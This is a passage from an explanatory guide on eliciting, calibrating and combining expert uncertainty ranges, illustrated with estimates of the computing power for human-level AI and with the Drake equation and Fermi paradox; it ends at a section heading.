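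Estimates of computing power tend to be wrong by a factor, so an interviewer should also raise or lower the value by factors when questioning a forecaster. He might start from a requirement she finds absurdly low, such as 10^10 FLOP/s, and go up tenfold at a time, asking whether she would bet at 19 to 1 that the truth is higher. The highest value at which she would still take the bet is the lower end of her range. He then works down from an absurdly high value to find the upper end. Percentages work poorly because they give a range that is uneven when measured in factors. For example, plus or minus 90% around 3,000 TFLOP/s gives 300 to 5,700, which is a factor of ten downwards and less than a factor of two upwards.

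The interviewer then challenges each end of the range. To test the low end, the interviewer asks her to suppose that engineers have run a human-level system at 10^12 FLOP/s, and to explain how they did it. If she quickly thinks of a plausible route, such as an algorithm that ignores most of what neurons do, she has probably given too little probability to values below her range. But a vivid story can still be unlikely, so she should estimate its probability before moving the low end.

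She should also write down her reasons for each end. Suppose she set the lower end at 10^14 because she assumed that every spike arriving at a synapse needs at least one operation. If someone later shows that a model can skip most spikes, readers who know her reason can revise the lower end instead of having to accept or reject it as it stands.

The forecaster must also choose the coverage. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which sought judgements from clinicians and policy specialists, used 80% intervals because these typically show less overconfidence than wider ones. Intervals of 80% are also easier to check. With 98% intervals, a calibrated person should miss less than once in twenty questions, so a short record is weak evidence of calibration.

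### Three protocols for several experts

Carlsmith's consultations informed his own judgement, but a forecaster can also ask several experts for ranges and combine them, using a method fixed in advance by a protocol. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, lists four prominent protocols: SHELF, Cooke's, IDEA and Delphi. In Delphi, experts receive anonymous feedback over several rounds.

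SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims to produce one distribution that the whole group accepts. A facilitator first teaches the experts some probability and goes through the evidence with them. Each expert then makes a private judgement. In the roulette method, for example, an expert spreads chips over bins to form a histogram. With twenty chips, each represents 5% of the probability, so an expert who puts one below 10^14 FLOP/s, one above 10^17 and eighteen in between has given a 90% range. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves, the experts explain and discuss their differences, and the group settles on a curve that might represent the beliefs of a rational, impartial listener who had heard the discussion. Someone keeps a written record. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes the facilitator's role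 as critical, since she has to manage any problems that arise during the session. SHELF is popular in medicine. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reports that over half of the clinical-trial publications it covered used some version of it.

*Had enough of experts?* (2024) summarises Roger Cooke's classical model, which pools experts' distributions without requiring the experts to agree, and weights each expert by calibration and information. To measure these, the analyst adds seed questions, whose answers she knows and the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th.

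The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far from those shares by chance. With N seed questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the analyst calculates I = Σ s ln(s/p) and compares 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For three invented experts answering twenty seed questions, this gives:

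| True values in the four intervals, lowest to highest | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

The information score is higher for more concentrated distributions. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores can easily differ a hundredfold between experts, while information scores usually differ much less, so experts can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that miss. Good seed questions are hard to find, because someone might be excellent at estimating the speeds of past supercomputers and have no idea how much of the brain's activity an AI system needs to copy.

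IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts look into the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. They see each other's answers without names and discuss them, mainly to find misunderstandings and share evidence. Each expert then privately answers again. The analyst rescales the new ranges to the same confidence level and averages the answers, usually with equal weights.

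| Stage | SHELF | Cooke's classical model | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Training and shared evidence | Seed questions with known answers | Experts look for evidence |
| First answers | Private | Private, on seed and target questions | Private |
| Discussion | After everyone sees the curves | Not needed | After everyone sees anonymous answers |
| Final answers | One distribution for the group | The first answers | Private revisions |
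| Combination | Agreement | Average weighted by performance | Usually an equal average |

The method of combining the experts' ranges, in the last row, can affect the result as much as the experts' estimates do. Suppose three experts give 90% ranges of 10^13 to 10^15, 10^14 to 10^16 and 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Averaging the ends on a logarithmic scale gives 10^14.3 to 10^16.3, which is two orders wide, the same as each expert's own range. If the analyst instead treats each range as a bell curve on that scale and pools the curves with equal weights, the 90% range runs from about 10^13.4 to 10^17.6, or 4.3 orders. The pooled range is wider because it includes the disagreement between the experts, which averaging the ends removes. A SHELF group would have to ask why the third expert is so far from the others, and might discover that she was estimating the computing power needed to emulate a brain.

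Group discussion can leave experts more uncertain, even as it makes them more consistent. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports this result from a study of risks to bays in New Zealand. The added uncertainty may well be appropriate, because people who set ranges on their own tend to make them too narrow.

### How often ranges miss

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested this in a study they first reported in 1969. Students gave 98% intervals for several quantities, so about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 42% did. The 50% intervals were also too narrow and contained only a third of the true values, according to a passage by Alpert and Raiffa quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability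 ranges* (2025). They added that telling people to widen their ranges wasn't good enough, because the error varied a lot between questions and between people.

Later work found similar results. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that 55–75% of true values typically fall outside 50% intervals and 20–45% fall outside 98% intervals, for both experts and lay people.

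Physicists' error bars have also been too narrow, even though physicists have more reason to be careful than students answering general questions. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with later ones. Their "surprise index" is the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviations, the index would have been 2%. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, it was between about 10% and 40%.

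One cause is an error shared by all estimates made with the same method. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The error was discovered fifteen years later. Henrion and Fischhoff also mention six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. More accurate measurements since then differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Two of Carlsmith's methods use the same spike count, so an error in that count would affect both.

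Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, checked the United Nations' 1972 projections of the 1985 populations of 133 countries, and US government projections of 1990 energy use made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Both sets gave low, middle and high figures without stating how likely the outcome was to fall between the low and the high, so he assumed 68%, which makes half the range one standard deviation. The curve that fits these projections puts almost half of outcomes more than two standard deviations from the middle, compared with 5% for a bell curve. The true record was worse, because he had excluded the most extreme misses, including about a quarter of the energy projections. Later energy forecasts had smaller errors but also narrower ranges, so large misses relative to the range were about as common.

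Shlyakhter's remedy is to multiply the width by a safety factor based on past errors. Under his fitted curves, a nominal 90% range must be about 1.9 times as wide to match the record of physical measurements, and about 3.8 times as wide to match the population and energy projections. The three independent factors in the previous section gave a 90% range of 1.73 orders. The first correction makes that 3.2 orders and the second 6.5. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together is the wrong arithmetic for independent factors, but the three orders it gave may therefore be about the right width for an overconfident forecaster. Combining the factors correctly and then adding a stated safety margin would still be better, because readers can see the margin and dispute it. No one knows how well a safety factor from measured constants or energy use carries over to orders of magnitude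 of brain computation.

Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster cite a study by J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker in which managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries, and the intervals contained the true value 38–58% of the time. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, fewer than half of the outcomes, on average, fell within experts' 75% intervals. Non-experts were even more overconfident, including those who scored well on a numeracy test. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, though he thinks the problem is tractable.

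Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute the forecasters' good calibration to predicting many similar events and soon learning what happened.

### How much the question matters

If overconfidence came mainly from asking the question badly, asking it better would remove it. Yaniv and Foster asked three separate groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, each group in a different way. The first group saw several scales for each question, from coarse to fine, and marked one interval on whichever scale felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked in conversation. The second gave 95% intervals. The third gave a best guess and then a plus-or-minus error.

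| Format | Intervals containing the truth | Average of people's median widths |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a scale and mark one interval | 55% | 11.4 |
| Give a 95% interval | 43% | 13.2 |
| Give a best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% | 12.9 |

The first group's advantage is mostly an artefact of the coarsest scale, which consisted of a single interval that always contained the answer. Without that scale, the hit rate falls to 46%. The differences in width were not significant either, even between people who had to be 95% sure and people chatting to a friend.

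These results also count slightly against the advice to ask for the ends first. The third group started from a best guess, which the advice is meant to prevent, and did about as well as the second group, which gave only the ends. Starting with the ends has no drawback, but a forecaster who does so shouldn't assume that she has dealt with overconfidence.

Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider each person's intervals would have to be to contain 95% of the answers. For the group that gave 95% intervals, the median factor was 17, and nobody needed less than 5. If errors followed a bell curve, widening the intervals by a factor of about 3.5 would raise a hit rate of 43% to 95%. The median factor is much larger because a few answers were wildly wrong. It is unsuitable for mechanical use in the running example, since it would widen a range of one order of magnitude to 17 orders of magnitude.

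### From known answers to distant technology

In all of these studies, somebody knew the answers or learned them within a few years. Long-range technology forecasts can seldom be checked that soon, and estimates of the requirement for human-level AI may never have a clear test. The studies therefore give good reason to suspect that such ranges are too narrow, but they don't show how much to widen them.

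Unlike a weather forecaster, a technology forecaster makes few similar forecasts and may wait decades for feedback. But someone who offers a thousandfold range has already admitted far more ignorance than the typical person in an experiment, and may have made the correction herself. The population and energy projections are the closest comparison, because they were real forecasts by institutions that took them seriously. However, they covered only three to thirteen years and concerned things that governments already counted.

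*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) says that most earlier attempts to forecast AI were not very effective. The one exception it gives is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 forecast, which extended a plot of chess programs' ratings going back to 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the human champion in 1997. Russell and Norvig had an accepted rating scale and thirty years of data, neither of which exists for "human-level AI".

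Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked specialists which research questions mattered most for AI forecasting. Checking forecasts that are still partly unresolved was among the highest priorities, although only twelve people rated the questions. A forecaster can do some of this checking herself by attaching short-term questions to her long-term range. For the running example, she could give a 90% range for the computation that the best model of a single neuron will use in two years. A miss wouldn't refute her range of 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s, but it would show that she understood one of its factors less well than she thought.

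### When a range is too wide

Widening every range would cure overconfidence, but it would also make the ranges less informative. Students in Yaniv and Foster's classes pointed out that one could achieve perfect calibration by answering 95% of the questions with something like "zero to one billion" and giving wrong answers to the other 5%. Nobody would learn anything from those answers, so calibration alone isn't enough to make a range good.

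Readers seem to care a great deal about how informative a range is. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people rank estimates. In one case, they gave people two estimates of the number of UN member countries in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and told them that the correct answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second included the correct answer. Yaniv and Foster think forecasters know that their audience prefers informative estimates. An audience notices at once whether an estimate is informative but may not find out for years whether it is accurate, so forecasters have an incentive to give ranges that are too narrow.

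The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author use the same idea to question the usual view that narrow ranges show overconfidence. Someone asked for a range may be making a guess that is broad enough to have a fair chance of being right and narrow enough to be informative, so a narrow range doesn't prove that she is too sure of herself. This is a reasonable defence of her, but if she labelled her guess "90%", a planner who believes the label will still prepare for too few outcomes.

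In Yaniv and Foster's data, people's intervals often missed the truth, but wider intervals went with larger errors. The average correlation between width and error was 0.71 to 0.82 across the three formats. The distance from the middle of the interval to the truth was typically about as large as the interval's whole width. If that held for a three-order range set by intuition, its middle would typically be wrong by two or three orders of magnitude, and the truth would often lie outside the range. A range from an untested forecaster is perhaps better read as a rough indication of the size of her error than as bounds on the true value.

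### The interval score

The interval score puts accuracy and informativeness into one number, and lower is better. For a range from l to u with coverage 1 − α, and a true value x:

Score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x lies outside the range)

The first term charges for width and the second for missing. At 90% coverage α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range costs 20. Measured in orders of magnitude, the running example competes with a narrower range like this:

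| True requirement, FLOP/s | Score of 10^14 to 10^17 | Score of 10^15 to 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^16.5 | 3 | 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 |
| 10^17.5 | 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 13 | 1 + 20 × 1.5 = 31 |

Suppose the wide range is sure to contain the truth and the narrow one misses by half an order of magnitude whenever it misses. If the narrow range misses with probability q, its expected score is 1 + 10q, which is lower than the wide range's 3 as long as q is below 20%. If its misses were a whole order, the limit would be 10%. A forecaster with good reason to believe the narrow range should therefore give it, even at some risk of being wrong. But if her narrow ranges missed 55% of the time, as in several of the experiments, their expected score in the half-order case would be 6.5, much worse than the wide range's 3.

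A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or hiding her uncertainty. Raising the top of her range by a small amount always adds that amount to her penalty, but it removes twenty times as much if the truth lies above the range. The change therefore improves her expected score only if she gives more than a 5% probability to values above the top. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so her best 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of what she actually believes.

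The score also makes the majority's preference for the wrong UN estimate look more reasonable. A narrow range that just misses can score better than a wide one that contains the answer, depending on the coverage the forecaster claimed. At 90% coverage, 140 to 150 scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and 50 to 300 scores 250, so the majority chose the better range, since lower scores are better. At 95%, the penalty doubles to 40, which raises the narrow range's score to 370 and makes the wide range better.

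For quantities like computing power, the score should use logarithms. In plain TFLOP/s, the wide range scores 99,900 whenever it contains the truth. The narrow range, 1,000 to 10,000, scores about 441,000 if the truth is half an order of magnitude above it, but only about 22,700 if the truth is half an order below. In the second case, the narrow range gets a better score than the wide one despite missing the truth by a factor of about three.

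### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

Scores and hit rates require questions that resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs surveys and tournaments on long-term risks, is collecting such questions for AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and others for forecasts every month. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the fourth round, on AI's effect on AI research and on AI companies' valuations, hiring and infrastructure. Superforecasters are people with proven forecasting records.

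The panel asks experts how unsure they are as well as what they expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half the variation in their forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts. If "variation" here means variance, and the forecasts follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the pooled range is √2 times as wide as a typical expert's. If a typical expert gave a three-order range, the pooled range would be about 4.2 orders. Interviewing a single expert, or plotting everybody's best guess without their ranges, would therefore capture only about 70% of the pooled width.

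The panellists also give reasons for their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them. Summaries of such material can cause problems too. After the fifth round, in February 2026, the company Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting. It said the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

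If one general trend moves faster than the expert panel expected, many AI benchmark results can land above the panel's ranges at once. Several such misses therefore shouldn't count as fully separate evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

In an earlier tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025 and that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This is a reason not to rely on subject knowledge alone when choosing whom to ask for a range. The result is little evidence of whether the ranges were wide enough, since two equally accurate groups can both be overconfident.

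Three years is also short compared with the horizons of many technology forecasts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI leaves open how short-run accuracy relates to medium-run accuracy, and hopes to find out as the tournament's questions about 2030 resolve.

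## Turning two endpoints into probabilities and dates

Readers usually want to turn a range into an answer, such as the chance that a certain machine will be fast enough, an expected cost, or a date. Besides the two endpoints, this requires a coverage (the probability that the range contains the true value) and a probability distribution. Different choices of coverage and distribution can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

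### Fitting a log-normal distribution

The log-normal is a natural first choice for a quantity that people tend to misjudge by a factor. It also suits a product of many independent factors, because the sum of their logarithms tends towards a bell curve. Let L and U be the base-10 logarithms of the endpoints, and suppose the probability outside the range splits evenly between the two sides. Then:

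- Middle: m = (L + U)/2
- Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude: s = (U − L)/(2z)
- Median = 10^m
- Mean = 10^m × e^((2.303 × s)²/2)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the range to either end. It is 1.282 for 80% coverage, 1.645 for 90% and 1.960 for 95%. The constant 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.

For a range of 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s, m is 15.5 and the median is 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at any coverage. The mean depends on the coverage. At 90% coverage, s is 3/(2 × 1.645) = 0.912 orders. The exponent is then 2.20, and e^2.20 is about 9, so the mean is about nine times the median.

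| Coverage of 10^14 to 10^17 | Standard deviation | Median, FLOP/s | Mean, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 orders | 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| 90% | 0.91 orders | 3.2 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^16 |
| 80% | 1.17 orders | 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 50% | 2.22 orders | 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^21 |

At 80% coverage the mean lies above the top of the range, because the 10% of probability above the top includes requirements of 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. These count ten and a hundred times as much towards the mean as 10^17 does. Values above the top supply about 92% of the mean at 80% coverage and about two thirds of it at 90%.

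The mean therefore depends mostly on the upper tail, which the forecaster said almost nothing about. Ruling out requirements above 10^18 removes only 1.6% of the probability from the 80% version, but it lowers the mean from 1.2 × 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^16. Anyone who quotes the mean of a fitted log-normal should check whether the forecaster believes in its upper tail.

The even split is also worth checking. Evidence about the brain supports this range's upper limit better than its lower limit, so a forecaster might put 15% of her probability below the range and 5% above it. The range still covers 80% of her probability, but the fitted median falls to 1.4 × 10^15 and the mean to 4.0 × 10^16.

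### Log-uniform and uniform distributions

A log-uniform distribution gives each order of magnitude the same probability. Its density at x is 1/(x × ln(u/l)), where l and u are the lower and upper endpoints, and its mean is (u − l)/ln(u/l). *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses this distribution for the rate at which civilisations appear, on the grounds that nobody can say beforehand whether the rate is of order 10 or 10^−10. An ordinary uniform distribution would instead give the same probability to intervals of equal width.

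| Distribution | Median | Mean | Below 10^15 | Above 10^16 | Above 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, 90% coverage | 3.2 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^16 | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| Log-normal, 80% coverage | 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| Log-uniform | 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Uniform | 5.0 × 10^16 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 0.9% | 90% | 0% |

A uniform distribution from 100 to 100,000 TFLOP/s implies a 90% chance that the requirement is above 10,000 TFLOP/s. People sometimes choose this distribution because it seems neutral, but that is a strong opinion, and few forecasters who give this range can hold it.

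The log-uniform distribution is easier to defend, but it rules out every value beyond the endpoints, which contradicts any stated coverage below 100%. A forecaster who wants a flat distribution and 90% coverage has to extend the range by a sixth of an order of magnitude at each end. The probabilities can also depend heavily on the endpoints. If a forecaster lowered the bottom from 10^14 to 10^4 out of caution, the probability of a value below 10^15 would rise from 33% to 85% without any new evidence.

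### Median, mean or tail

The median is the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall below. It suits someone who needs a single planning figure and for whom an estimate ten times too high is about as harmful as one ten times too low. It barely depends on the tails, so two forecasters who disagree about extreme cases can still agree on the median.

Many decisions depend on a threshold instead. If a company has a machine that sustains 10^16 FLOP/s and wants to know whether the machine could run a human-level system, it needs the probability that the requirement is above 10^16. Both log-normals and the log-uniform give about 30%, so the company needn't choose between them. A government worried that a single chip might be enough would look at the low end of the range, where the three distributions agree just as closely. They differ further out, where the probability of a requirement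 above 10^18 is 0.3% under the 90% log-normal, 1.6% under the 80% one and zero under the log-uniform.

The mean is the right figure when costs are proportional to the quantity and somebody will pay them in full. If a funder promises to cover the computing bill for a human-level system, however large, her expected bill is the price of computing times the mean requirement. Under the 90% log-normal, the actual bill has an 85% chance of being smaller, because unlikely but enormous bills account for most of the expectation. If the funder would walk away above some limit, she should apply that limit to each possible bill before averaging.

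An average also depends on whether the quantity is expressed as computing power per system or as the number of systems a given amount of computing power can run. Suppose a data centre sustains 10^17 FLOP/s, and its owner wants to know how many human-level systems it could run at once. Dividing 10^17 by the mean requirement gives 3.5. Dividing it by each possible requirement and averaging the results gives about 290, because very low requirements produce very large numbers of systems, which dominate the average. The median is 32 with either method. The mean requirement is a valid average, but dividing by it doesn't give the average number of systems.

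### From orders of magnitude to years

If a resource grows by a constant factor each year, the width of a range in orders of magnitude can be converted into years. A thousandfold range spans about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. The resource takes 10 years to grow that much if it doubles every 12 months, 15 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 20 years if it doubles every 24 months. If it grows fourfold a year, it takes about five years.

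Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives growth rates for several resources. Epoch AI also gives a longer trend starting in 2010.

| Resource | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 4.3 |
| Training compute of AI models generally, since 2010 | 4.4× | 4.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 7.5 |
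| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 17 |

The same range of requirements can therefore correspond to four years or seventeen, depending on the growth rate. The running example concerns how fast a finished system runs, so for someone with a fixed budget the relevant rate is growth in performance per dollar. Training compute grows faster mainly because companies spend more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold rise in training compute at the current pace would multiply the cost of a training run by roughly 200. Growth in chip sales measures how much hardware the whole world adds, which affects how many systems could run but is a poor guide to what one laboratory can afford.

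To get dates, a forecaster also needs a starting point. Suppose a laboratory's budget buys 10^15 FLOP/s of achieved speed at the end of 2026, about what one Rubin chip might deliver. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same budget will buy the median requirement in late 2029 and the top of the range in mid-2038. On the same trend, it would have bought the bottom of the range in early 2021.

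Under exponential growth, the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so a log-normal requirement gives a bell curve of dates. The mean and median dates are therefore the same, although the mean requirement is higher than the median. Here both dates are late 2029, with a standard deviation of 5.3 years. A forecaster who first averages the requirement to get 2.9 × 10^16 and then looks up when the laboratory can afford it gets 2035, which is more than five years too late.

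These dates assume that performance per dollar keeps improving. The web application that Rayhawk and colleagues described had users enter separately how long they expected Moore's law, the long-run trend of cheaper and denser chips, to last. If performance per dollar stopped improving after ten years, the laboratory's budget would never buy more than about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Under the 90% log-normal, the remaining 9% of the probability, for requirements above that level, would then have no date. Rayhawk and colleagues found that once users had entered such distributions, their favourite scenario often received less than half of the total probability. The dates are also only for hardware, which can't serve this purpose until the software is written.

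### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Moving from single values to ranges can do more than blur an answer. The clearest example comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of planets, some of which ought to have produced civilisations, and the absence of any sign of them. People often estimate how many civilisations to expect with the Drake equation:

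N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In the Drake equation, N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, gave every factor in the equation a probability distribution.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
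| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | Almost 0 to almost 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10^10 |

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a log-uniform distribution for every factor except f_l, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. It derives f_l from the rate at which life begins in a suitable environment, and gives that rate a log-normal distribution spanning roughly 100 orders of magnitude. The range is so wide because the first living thing may have required a long sequence of molecules to come together by chance, and nobody knows how long. In about half of the draws from the resulting distribution, nearly every habitable planet develops life,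 and in the rest almost none does.

A toy example from the paper, retold by Lumina, a company that sells modelling software, shows how single estimates can hide a large chance of finding nothing. Suppose nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each is exactly 0.1. Among 10^11 stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10^−44. Now suppose each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability. The expected number is still 100, because each factor averages 0.1, but the median falls to about 9 and the chance of finding none rises to 21%. A few very small factors are enough to leave the galaxy empty, while the rare cases in which all nine are large keep the average high.

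The same thing happens in the full equation. When Lumina entered the median of each distribution as a single value, it got 2,000 civilisations in the galaxy and practically no chance that the galaxy is empty. With the full distributions, the paper's mean was 27 million and its median 0.32. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, quote the paper's probability that we are alone as 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. A silent sky would therefore astonish only someone who looked at the mean and ignored the rest of the distribution.

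Sandberg and colleagues then found that the silence should lower the estimates for life and intelligence much more than the estimate for how long civilisations last, because the lifespan is uncertain by only about seven orders of magnitude. The silence is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations like ours tend to be short-lived. The same principle applies to estimates of brain computation. If the factors are independent and log-normal, evidence about their product shifts each factor's estimate, on a log scale, in proportion to the square of the width of its range. If someone showed that Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate was an order of magnitude too high, two thirds of the correction on that scale would fall on the FLOPs per spike, because its range is twice as wide as each of the other two.

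### Does the conclusion depend on the distributions?

It largely does, and f_l matters most. Lumina considers the paper's range for f_l implausibly wide and tried several alternatives, including a second version from the paper itself. That version splits the rate into the time available, the volume of suitable material and the rate per unit of volume.

| Treatment of f_l | Median N | Mean N | Chance that N is below 1 |
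|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's log-normal rate | 1.8 | 27.8 million | 48% |
| Paper's three-part rate | 10^−66 | 8.9 million | 84% |
| Exactly 16% | 500 | 8.9 million | 17% |
| Beta distribution with a mean of 9% | 170 | 5 million | 23% |

The two middle rows have the same mean but lead to nearly opposite conclusions. In the three-part version, there is a 16% chance that almost every habitable planet has life and an 84% chance that almost none does. Fixing f_l at 16% instead makes it certain that about one habitable planet in six has life.

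Lumina's 48% in the first row should have matched the paper's 52%. Baak and Snoek also got 48% for the galaxy, and they got 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe. The likely cause is reading the standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms instead of orders of magnitude. In natural logarithms, 50 is only about 22 orders of magnitude, which gives roughly 48% and 26%. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude gives about 52% and 39%. The mistake hardly changes the result for the galaxy but lowers the result for the universe by about a third.

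A more ordinary range for f_l removes the chance that the observable universe is empty. Suppose life begins on between 0.1% and 100% of habitable planets, the range that the paper uses for intelligence. With every factor at its minimum, the galaxy has 10^−8 civilisations. The observable universe has about 7 × 10^10 times as many stars as the galaxy, according to Baak and Snoek's counts, so even this minimum implies several hundred civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy is still about a quarter.

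Sandberg replies in a Q&A about the paper that the result comes mainly from the vast ranges and the details matter little. He and his co-authors also drew values at random from published estimates of each factor. He thinks these estimates lean towards optimism because sceptics write fewer papers on the subject, but they still gave about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 8% for the visible universe. He adds that anyone who enters a narrow range for a factor should justify it.

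The reply is convincing for the galaxy. The paradox dissolves if the chance of an empty galaxy is large enough to make silence unsurprising, and either 17% or 84% is large enough. Someone who wanted to restore the paradox would have to show that f_l can't be tiny, and nobody knows enough about the origin of life to do that. The claim about the whole observable universe is much less convincing, because it depends on the probability that f_l is below about one in a billion, and there are no data for values that small.

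Baak and Snoek dispute that claim with a different argument. They count humanity as one observed civilisation, rejecting the usual view that our existence tells us nothing about how common life is because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of even one appearing would have been less than 5%, so they exclude such values. This lowers their estimate of the chance that we are alone from 26% to 2.4% for the universe, but only from 48% to 32% for the galaxy. They acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute whether humanity can be counted this way.

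Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, change the equation itself. They argue that the number of civilisations in the galaxy matters less than whether any was close enough, and active at the right time, for its signals to reach us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have detected them. Across a wide range of parameters, their median probability of contact is below 0.42 even if habitable planets are common. That median also depends on which parameter values they sampled, but it is useful to know that silence is unsurprising under a model with a different structure too.

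The method is easy to misapply when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which it treats as six steps that must all happen. The average answers of 42 survey respondents multiply to 18.7%, but the essay argues that means are misleading and gives 1.6% as its best estimate. The risk could well be low, as the essay argues, but someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 80% should bet as though it were 8.9%, the mean, even though the median is 1%. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord avoided this problem by calculating the probability of an empty galaxy from the whole distribution, rather than taking a typical value of N as their answer.

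## Tracing a range to its source

All of these calculations need a coverage and a clear account of what the endpoints measure. When a range arrives without them, the reader has to go back to whoever gave it first. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Search for the exact words.
2. Convert the units and search again.
3. Follow each citation back to a document whose author derives the number or presents it as a judgement. That document is the primary source.
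4. Read the derivation and redo the arithmetic.
5. Check the inputs against later measurements.
6. Look for other versions of the document, and for postscripts.
7. Record where the trail ends and which links remain unproven.

A document whose numbers match the range still needs checking, because it may concern a different quantity or its author may have since changed their mind.

### Searching in other units

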